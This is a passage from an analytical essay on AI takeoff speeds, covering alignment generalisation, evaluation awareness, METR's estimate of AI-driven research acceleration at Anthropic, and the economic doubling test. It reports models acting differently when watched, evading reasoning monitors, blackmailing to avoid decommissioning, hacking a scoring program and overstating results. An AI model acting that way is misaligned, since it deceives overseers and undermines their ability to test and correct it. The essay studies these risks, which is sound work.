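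These studies are more favourable than one assessment from inside Anthropic. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because research papers tend to concentrate on methods that worked, and Kutasov and colleagues tried several that barely did. Lindsey's remark counts against the idea that good behaviour spreads by default. It doesn't show that alignment gets worse as capability rises, because a method can generalise poorly in both weak and strong models.

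### When a model knows it is being tested

All of these measurements become less reliable if a model can recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it believes a situation is real, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction q of tests. Then:

measured rate = (1 − q) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real and never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If its successor misbehaves twice as often in situations it believes are real but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2%.

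There is some empirical evidence of this danger. ICLR Blogposts describes experiments from 2024 in which some models behaved better when they thought somebody was monitoring them, and sometimes wrote down this strategy in their private reasoning. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

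This makes OpenAI's finding of roughly equal alignment scores harder to interpret. If models misbehaved only when they didn't recognise a test, and recognition rose from 50% to 60% of tests, an unchanged score would mean that their rate of misbehaviour in seemingly real situations had risen by a quarter. If recognising a test made no difference to their behaviour, an unchanged score would not imply any such increase. Testers would need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it.

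Researchers can reduce the problem. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have been trained on it. When Chen and colleagues aligned the early version of Opus 4.8, they rejected any training data that made it more likely to notice evaluations. But a capable enough model may recognize that a situation is staged even if it was never trained on a description of it. The experiment that would best test for a sharp left turn is therefore likely to become less informative as models approach the capabilities at which the turn might happen.

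### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI blackmail and cheating as signs of "alien drives", while Barnett and colleagues regard the same behaviour as all too human. It is hard to tell which reading is right from the behaviour alone. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model reasons that being decommissioned would prevent it from achieving its goal, and decides to threaten to reveal an engineer's affair. Soares expects almost any capable system to be concerned with its survival, but the threat could come from a television drama, so the example fits both readings.

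Changing a model's training gives better evidence about where the behaviour comes from. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the model was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AIs usually do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They then trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Stories would have been less likely to help so much if the blackmail had come mainly from a drive that arose independently of human writing. This favours the "human" explanation, though it does not account for the remaining 19%.

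Cheating on tasks probably has a different cause. ICLR Blogposts describes how OpenAI's o3 searched a scoring program for the correct answers and interfered with its timing so that slow code appeared almost infinitely fast. People cheat too, but a model doesn't need to imitate them if cheating earns a reward. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* suggests how such training might produce stranger drives. An AI with human-like empathy might waste effort wondering whether endless calculus problems were worth doing, and so lose out to an AI whose odd goals suited the work better. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards it.

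The labels "alien" and "human" would be more useful if each side turned them into forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict that as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, more misbehaviour will have no human precedent and will persist when developers change the stories a model reads. Barnett and colleagues could predict that misbehaviour will remain recognisably human and respond to such changes. The newest cases fit the second forecast better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers, all of which people also do at work. But researchers mostly test for kinds of wrongdoing they already know, so they would be more likely to miss an alien failure than a human one.

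To find failures that nobody has tests for yet, Chen and colleagues propose training a system to predict the new failures of each generation of models from what was known about the previous one. They would check its accuracy on past generations. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics could make the same kind of prediction before each major release.

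## How fast is AI speeding up AI research, and what speed would tell the models apart?

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and thinks most of the extra speed came from AI helping with the research. Gradualists expected a partial speed-up like this to come before any runaway. But it arrived sooner than many forecasters expected, and it may grow if each improvement makes the next one easier.

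### The reactor comparison

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies with the example of a nuclear reactor. Its multiplication factor, k, is the number of new neutrons per neutron, and the reactor's output at k = 0.999, just below the critical value of 1, is hugely different from its output at k = 1.001. Yudkowsky accepts that mediocre self-improvement will come first, but he objects that Christiano assumes it will come years earlier, when it could come only a month or even an hour earlier.

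A reactor below the critical point still amplifies, however. As an illustration, suppose a small source feeds neutrons into the pile. Each of them produces k more on average, those produce k², and so on, so the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

The pile's output is therefore twice its source at k = 0.5, ten times at k = 0.9 and a thousand times at Yudkowsky's 0.999. Operators would see the output climb well before the reaction ran away. For AI, the source is the progress people would make without its help, and k is how much further progress each unit of progress produces by making AI a better research assistant. If AI doubles the speed of research, k is about 0.5.

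The faster k rises, the less warning the operators get. If it rises by 0.1 a year, they see a twofold output five years before the runaway and a tenfold output one year before. If it goes from 0.5 to 1 in a month, they see the twofold output only a month before the runaway. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept the formula, since they disagree only about how fast k will rise.

The amplification also takes time to build up. At k = 0.9, the output takes 22 generations of neutrons to pass nine times the source. If a generation of AI is the roughly two months between a model and the successor it helps to build, 22 generations take nearly four years. If k were rising fast, an estimate of k based on the visible speed-up would therefore be too low.

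### Returns to research

The reactor comparison leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. A simple model from economics includes it. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can do, and let I be the research input:

growth rate of A ∝ I^a / A^b

Here a measures how strongly extra input speeds up progress, and b measures how steeply ideas get harder to find. Progress stays steady as long as I^a grows in proportion to A^b, so each doubling of the input then produces a/b doublings of A. The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r.

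Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so the input grows in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b) = A^(b(r − 1)).

If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. With b = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

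| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total length of all later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | About 81 months after the first |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 12 months after the first |

No real system can double infinitely many times, so the last column is only a rough guide to how long people would have before progress became too fast to follow. After the first doubling, they would have more than six years at r = 1.2 and one year at r = 2.

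An r above 1 is therefore compatible with gradualism. In 2021 Christiano himself expected AI efficiency to double about once a year while people did the research and about every six months once AI did most of it, with each later doubling taking less time than the one before. A sharp threshold needs either a much higher r or a sudden change in how much of the research AI can do.

No laboratory yet has AI doing all its research, so nobody can measure r in that setting. Today's speed-up is a poor substitute for that measurement, since progress can accelerate just because AI is taking over more of the work. This would happen for a while even if r were below 1.

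### The dispute about computing power

The table assumes that twice as much AI labour means twice as much research. But researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested this formula for the speed of software progress:

speed = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour then makes research only 1.46 times as fast. An automated loop would speed up only if r were above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so the r of 1.2 in the table would no longer be enough.

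The r needed for acceleration may be lower, though, because a better model does more than a larger number of copies of a weaker one. If each doubling of A quadrupled the useful labour instead of doubling it, an r of just over 0.9 would be enough. So whether the loop accelerates depends on how much labour better software provides, how much that labour speeds up research on a fixed stock of chips, and how far research improves the software.

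Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI takeoff, divides the loop in the same way. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he concludes that better models provide much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind less about whether chips are a bottleneck. A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims he has seen economists make about bottlenecks, but chips could still become one later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs. He thinks research effort improves AI only slightly more than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well.

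Overall, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting runaway progress afterwards. This distinction helps compare the two models, because a gradualist can accept that automation is close and still doubt that runaway progress will follow.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment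 but used Anthropic's models for free.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did get the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

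METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
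| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

The main figure means that Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they would have in two years at the old pace. But the 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree that about 2 was right.

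The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is the most troubling part of the table. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including those companies' models would distort the comparison. The true speed-up would be nearer 1.4 in the first case and nearer 1.9 in the second.

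The data from unreleased models also weaken the case that progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old slope, as public models released up to July seemed to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that this account was defensible until the internal models appeared on the graph, and that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. If so, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than the headline figure.

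### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain. At that share, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8 if progress is twice as fast overall, or about 1.3 if it is 1.4 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

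Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say only that it had seen certain intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, because a convincing explanation of why research has sped up would also help others speed up theirs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

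METR had some incentive to be gentle because it needs companies to let it in again, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this gives a strong reason to think the estimate is too high or too low, but it is a reason to want a second estimate from a different company.

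nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, gives the best rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that change to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then they also improved about twice as fast. If AI assistance were now speeding up the whole field, one might expect the fastest company to be moving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same amount. Anthropic may simply have received the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

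Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly fits this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But it came out in April, so it doesn't cover the later models that METR relied on. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with a late boost from reasoning training. The dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then.

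Future data could show whether Anthropic's models are improving faster because of a late boost from reasoning training or because of growing help from AI. If the cause is reasoning training, they should keep improving at a steady twofold rate. If it is growing help from AI, the rate should rise further, and OpenAI should see a second acceleration, since its coding agents are about as good as Anthropic's.

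Karthik Tadepalli raises another objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He accepts that AI is speeding up researchers but attributes less of the acceleration to it. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection, because experiments use a separate budget.

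A rough calculation shows why AI's share falls so far. If labour and research compute both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up under Greenblatt's formula. If other factors accounted for a fifth of the whole acceleration, as METR's 80% figure would allow, AI's share would be 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%.

This would matter for the loop even though the total speed-up stayed the same. Writing better code does not give an AI more chips, which somebody has to pay for, build and connect to power. The more the acceleration depends on chips, the easier it is for outsiders to see it coming and for governments to limit it.

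### Why a fourfold uplift can mean less than twice the progress

In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times faster at their work, while Anthropic said that overall progress was less than twice as fast. In informal polls in October, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

Extra labour first runs into the shortage of chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold researcher uplift makes software progress 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. But software is only part of the improvement in AI, since companies also train each model with more computing power. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take software progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. This implies that software provided between half and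 two-thirds of the earlier progress. Combining her range with Greenblatt's formula gives the following:

| Researcher uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 to 2.9 times |

Cotra uses a slightly different formula, in which labour and research compute matter equally, and concludes that doubling overall progress requires an uplift of roughly four to nine times. She then accounts for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of rapid progress, researchers need even more help to maintain the new speed, so her best guess for the uplift today is about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth more than having ten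 times as many researchers.

Her estimate is close to the staff's own twelvefold figure but only weakly confirms it. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic what question had produced the fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it.

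Controlled trials are no longer an easy alternative. METR (2026) reports that when it tried to repeat its experiment, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced to estimate how much AI had increased their output. According to Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI gave them no help with the other half, their total output would be 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as high. This figure changes little if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

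Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what counts as code. In the early-2025 trial, developers working with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for each task. If the same were true at Anthropic, his estimate would fall to around 2. Researchers may also be using AI to write code that adds little to the research and that they wouldn't have written by hand. His central estimate for coding alone is about 2.5, which would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast under the formulas above. Explaining METR's twofold figure for October therefore requires something more, such as better models since the spring, help with tasks other than coding, or extra computing power for experiments.

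### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simplified example shows how compounding can produce such short timelines. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings what used to take two, and that each such gain doubles the speed again. The next two years' worth of progress would take six months, and the two years' worth after that would take three months. If this pattern continued, the whole series would fit into two years. Cotra's extrapolation is even steeper.

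Cotra's extrapolation relies on a weak assumption, that every equal amount of progress doubles the speed. This may fail because, as she argues herself, ideas get harder to find, so part of each gain in research labour goes into keeping the existing pace. If reasoning training caused much of the last year's acceleration, the starting rate is also wrong. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The extrapolation is best treated as a possibility that the evidence does not rule out, which is still alarming because the outcome could come so soon.

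Other forecasts are somewhat slower. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic committed in advance to a definition of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the company's July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, the definition has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

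Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

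In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold fixed in advance is better than one picked after seeing the data, but this threshold has two defects as a test between the two models. An expectation is enough to meet it, which is sensible for a warning but makes the date it was met less informative. It also uses a different baseline from METR's. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% above its average for March 2024 to October 2025, METR's 1.9 would become about 1.6.

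The episode also supports part of the gradualist case, because outsiders learned about the acceleration while people still controlled the research. But the public didn't hear until November that METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold. At twice the old speed, research advances as much in those four months as it used to in eight.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

In most of the help that METR describes, AI carries out ideas that people chose. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try many more. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw "signs of life".

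In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the method.

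Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with a twofold speed-up, because an assistant that runs experiments quickly can save researchers a lot of time even if it rarely has a good idea. But as long as people must supply the ideas, their time limits how fast the loop can go, and the returns to research do not yet determine on their own whether it keeps accelerating.

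Epoch AI's test could become one of the better ways to compare the models, because it measures something both sides think is important. A gradualist would expect AI systems' share of the human gain to rise over several generations, say from 15% to 30% and then 60%. A sharp-threshold proponent could expect it to stay low and then reach 100% or more within a generation. Each test needs a new human discovery, since later systems will have read about the old one, and this limits how often anyone can repeat it. The two results from October are too few to show a trend.

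### What the next doublings would show

The twofold speed-up slightly favours the gradualist model. AI has been mediocre at speeding up its own development for months, and Christiano predicted that this stage would come before AI was great at it. Yudkowsky suggested that the gap between the two stages might be a month or an hour. That looks less likely than it did, though he could answer that the gap should be measured only from when AI does the research by itself. If a gradualist had given an 80% probability to several months of partial acceleration before full automation, and a sharp-threshold proponent had given it 50%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6, or about 0.7 bits of evidence for gradualism.

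The size and timing of the speed-up favour a faster feedback loop. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An unexpectedly large speed-up is more likely if feedback is strong, and strong feedback makes a narrow threshold more likely. If the observed speed-up was therefore 1.4 times as likely under the sharp-threshold model as under the gradualist one, it offsets about 0.5 bits of the evidence for gradualism. That leaves a net 0.2 bits for gradualism, but the figures are too rough to be certain which model the evidence favours.

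Later doublings would provide much more evidence about the loop, because small differences in r accumulate. In the toy model, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if r is 1.2 and 13.8 months if it is 0.8. METR's present margin of error could easily hide that gap. The fourth doubling takes 7.9 and 18.2 months, respectively. If measurements of doubling times have a typical error of about 30%, the second doubling provides about 0.6 bits of evidence on average, the third 2.5 and the fourth 5.5.

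That evidence would distinguish a loop that accelerates from one that slows down. Distinguishing Christiano's expectations from Yudkowsky's would also require measuring how steep the acceleration is. If each doubling took about a tenth less time than the one before, there would be years to study new systems and correct mistakes. If each took half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings together would take about as long as the first. Slowing doublings would be evidence against a runaway from software alone, but not against the view that AI could defeat attempts to correct it even without one.

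The measurements may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Measurement can also be too slow to keep up with progress. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, while the fourth doubling in the toy model would take about six and a half weeks at r = 2.

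## Does the four-year economic doubling test separate slow from fast takeoff?

Christiano's test separates moderate from very steep economic acceleration, which is different from separating gradual AI progress from a sudden jump. AI can improve smoothly and still produce a fast takeoff by his definition. AI could also become dangerous before it has much effect on economic statistics, and the test's result would probably come too late to act on. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, which is consistent with both models of risk.

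### The criterion and its precedents

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At a steady rate, doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At the present rate of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean four years of growth at about six times the present rate.

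Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratio would stay at about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%. In his historical data, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then all had ratios below 2.

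The only known exceptions are much older. AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), looked for times when world output doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. The same probably happened between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years and the sparse records contain no earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

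Estimates for such early periods rely heavily on guesses about population. Christiano had thought his threshold was beyond any plausible precedent and accepted that he was wrong, but he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less abrupt. Even so, both exceptions come from around the beginning of agriculture, one of the few economic changes as large as the one people expect from AI. History makes a fast takeoff look unusual, but it doesn't rule one out.

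### How smooth growth can fail the test

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and the rest. If the AI part grows much faster than the rest, it stays too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. AI can therefore progress gradually for years while total output hardly changes.

Christiano's reply to the post considers a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the figures are:

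| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/81 | 1.012 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1/27 | 1.037 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1.111 | 20% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.333 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | |

The first one-year doubling takes total output from 2 to 4. In the four years before it, output grows from 1.012 to 2, a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. AI Impacts read the criterion as requiring the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts, and on that reading this is a fast takeoff.

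But Christiano's wording could also mean that the four-year doubling only has to finish before the one-year doubling ends. The same takeoff then counts as slow, because output completes a four-year doubling about eight days after the one-year doubling begins. The two readings therefore classify this takeoff differently because of a gap of about eight days, which can hardly matter for AI risk.

Tripling falls almost exactly on the boundary. The next table shows the factor by which total output grows in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, for several rates of AI growth. On the strict reading, a takeoff is slow if this factor is at least 2.

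| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth of total output if human output is fixed | Growth of total output if human output grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.85 times | 3.13 times |
| 3 times | 1.98 times | 2.19 times |
| 4 times | 1.50 times | 1.67 times |
| 10 times | 1.12 times | 1.26 times |

AI output grows smoothly in every row, so the test measures how steep the curve is. A fast result would be weak evidence for claim A, that capabilities jump. It would be somewhat better evidence for claim B, that the chance to correct mistakes ends at a narrow point, because people would have less time to study each new system.

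The last column reflects Christiano's first reply to the post, which was that human output would be growing too. If human output grows 3% a year, the boundary moves from AI output multiplying by just under 3 each year to multiplying by about 3.2. He still raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it on scenarios close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to more extreme scenarios where the world goes almost straight from ordinary life to superintelligence.

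Christiano also expected several things to make takeoff slower than the simple sum implies. People and AI produce more together than the total of what each could produce alone. For example, an AI that can handle only short tasks is much more useful when people plan the longer projects. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. Chips and factories also take time to build, and investment in AI becomes harder to multiply once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

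However, AI companies may use much of their AI labour to improve AI. If half of it went into research, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions, while AI's share of world output was still small.

One reader replied that the benefit of combining people and AI would be small enough to ignore, but that they would expect a slow takeoff if persuaded otherwise. This disagreement is easier to test than the one about world output, because researchers can already compare AI working alone with AI working alongside people.

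### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting no acceleration

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky describes economic growth staying at about 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. If an AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, that could count as the first one-year doubling, and he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

His first reason is that regulation and slow institutions limit growth more than a shortage of good ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Governments could greatly increase world output by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to. He expected them to stop AIs from building houses too.

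His second reason is that a four-year doubling requires a peculiar kind of AI. It must be general enough to transform the whole economy, yet neither it nor any competitor's AI can become general enough to end the world during those four years. Prototypes are also more advanced than the products on the market. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would have taken a few years too long to approve it.

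Christiano answered that AI could improve the production of factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and he thought it unlikely that every jurisdiction would refuse to build them. He also thought adoption would not have to be very wide, since Google already made up about 1% of the American economy and he could imagine it and its peers reaching 10% to 20%. He expected deployment times to shrink gradually, because today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI would be quick, and there should be systems in between.

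Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is plausible for medicine and housing but much less so for software, which needs few permits. His second argument depends on how quickly AI improves once it is economically important. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, weaker systems may not have time to double the economy even if progress is smooth, so the test partly measures when powerful AI arrives. Christiano thought transformative AI would most likely arrive in the 2030s, and said a slow takeoff is hard to picture mainly for people who expect transformative AI in the 2020s.

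### A point of no return before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts search, objects to using economic output as the measure even if growth eventually accelerates. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI abilities that could bring this about may differ from those that could speed up growth, and the delays may differ too, so the two need not happen together. New products may need years to spread through the economy, while a hostile AI would only need to neutralise its opponents.

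Kokotajlo compares this with European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. The comparison is loose, because the conquests took centuries and the conquerors were human. He does not rely on it heavily, and he thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

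When they discussed this, Christiano replied that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so AI could speed up growth in the months or years before substantially better versions replace it. This would shorten the delay, but the delay would still matter if AI improved quickly enough. Davidson also accepts that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. METR thinks Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, while world economic growth has hardly changed, which is already a mild example. Output that stays on trend is therefore poor evidence against claim B.

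### What the output figures leave out

Statisticians measure real output by correcting for price changes, and the result depends on which goods they include. For example, people might spend equally on two kinds of goods, with AI making only the first kind cheaper. If its price falls to a tenth, the original purchases cost 55% of what they used to, so the same spending buys 1.82 times as much. If its price falls to a ten-thousandth, the same spending buys 2.00 times as much, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes measured output by only 10%.

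Statisticians update their baskets as people's spending changes, which would alter these figures, but goods that AI can't make cheaply would still limit measured growth. Davidson finds a similar limit in his growth model, where unlimited mental labour from AI raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might increase output by much less than a factor of two.

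Christiano replied that the test's result depends on how one values what AI produces, especially research whose benefits come later. He imagined alien accountants calculating the present value of everything on Earth, and thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that measure. This measure may be closer to what he originally meant, but no statistical office publishes it.

Davidson suggests a simpler measure, the time for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year, excluding recoveries from wars and disasters. World growth last exceeded 5% in 2006. In the economy with fixed human output, the rise would take about 16 months if AI output tripled every year and seven months if it grew tenfold every year. With this measure, a difference of a few days would not decide the result, but the result would still depend on regulation and on what statisticians count.

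### Bets that pay out near the end

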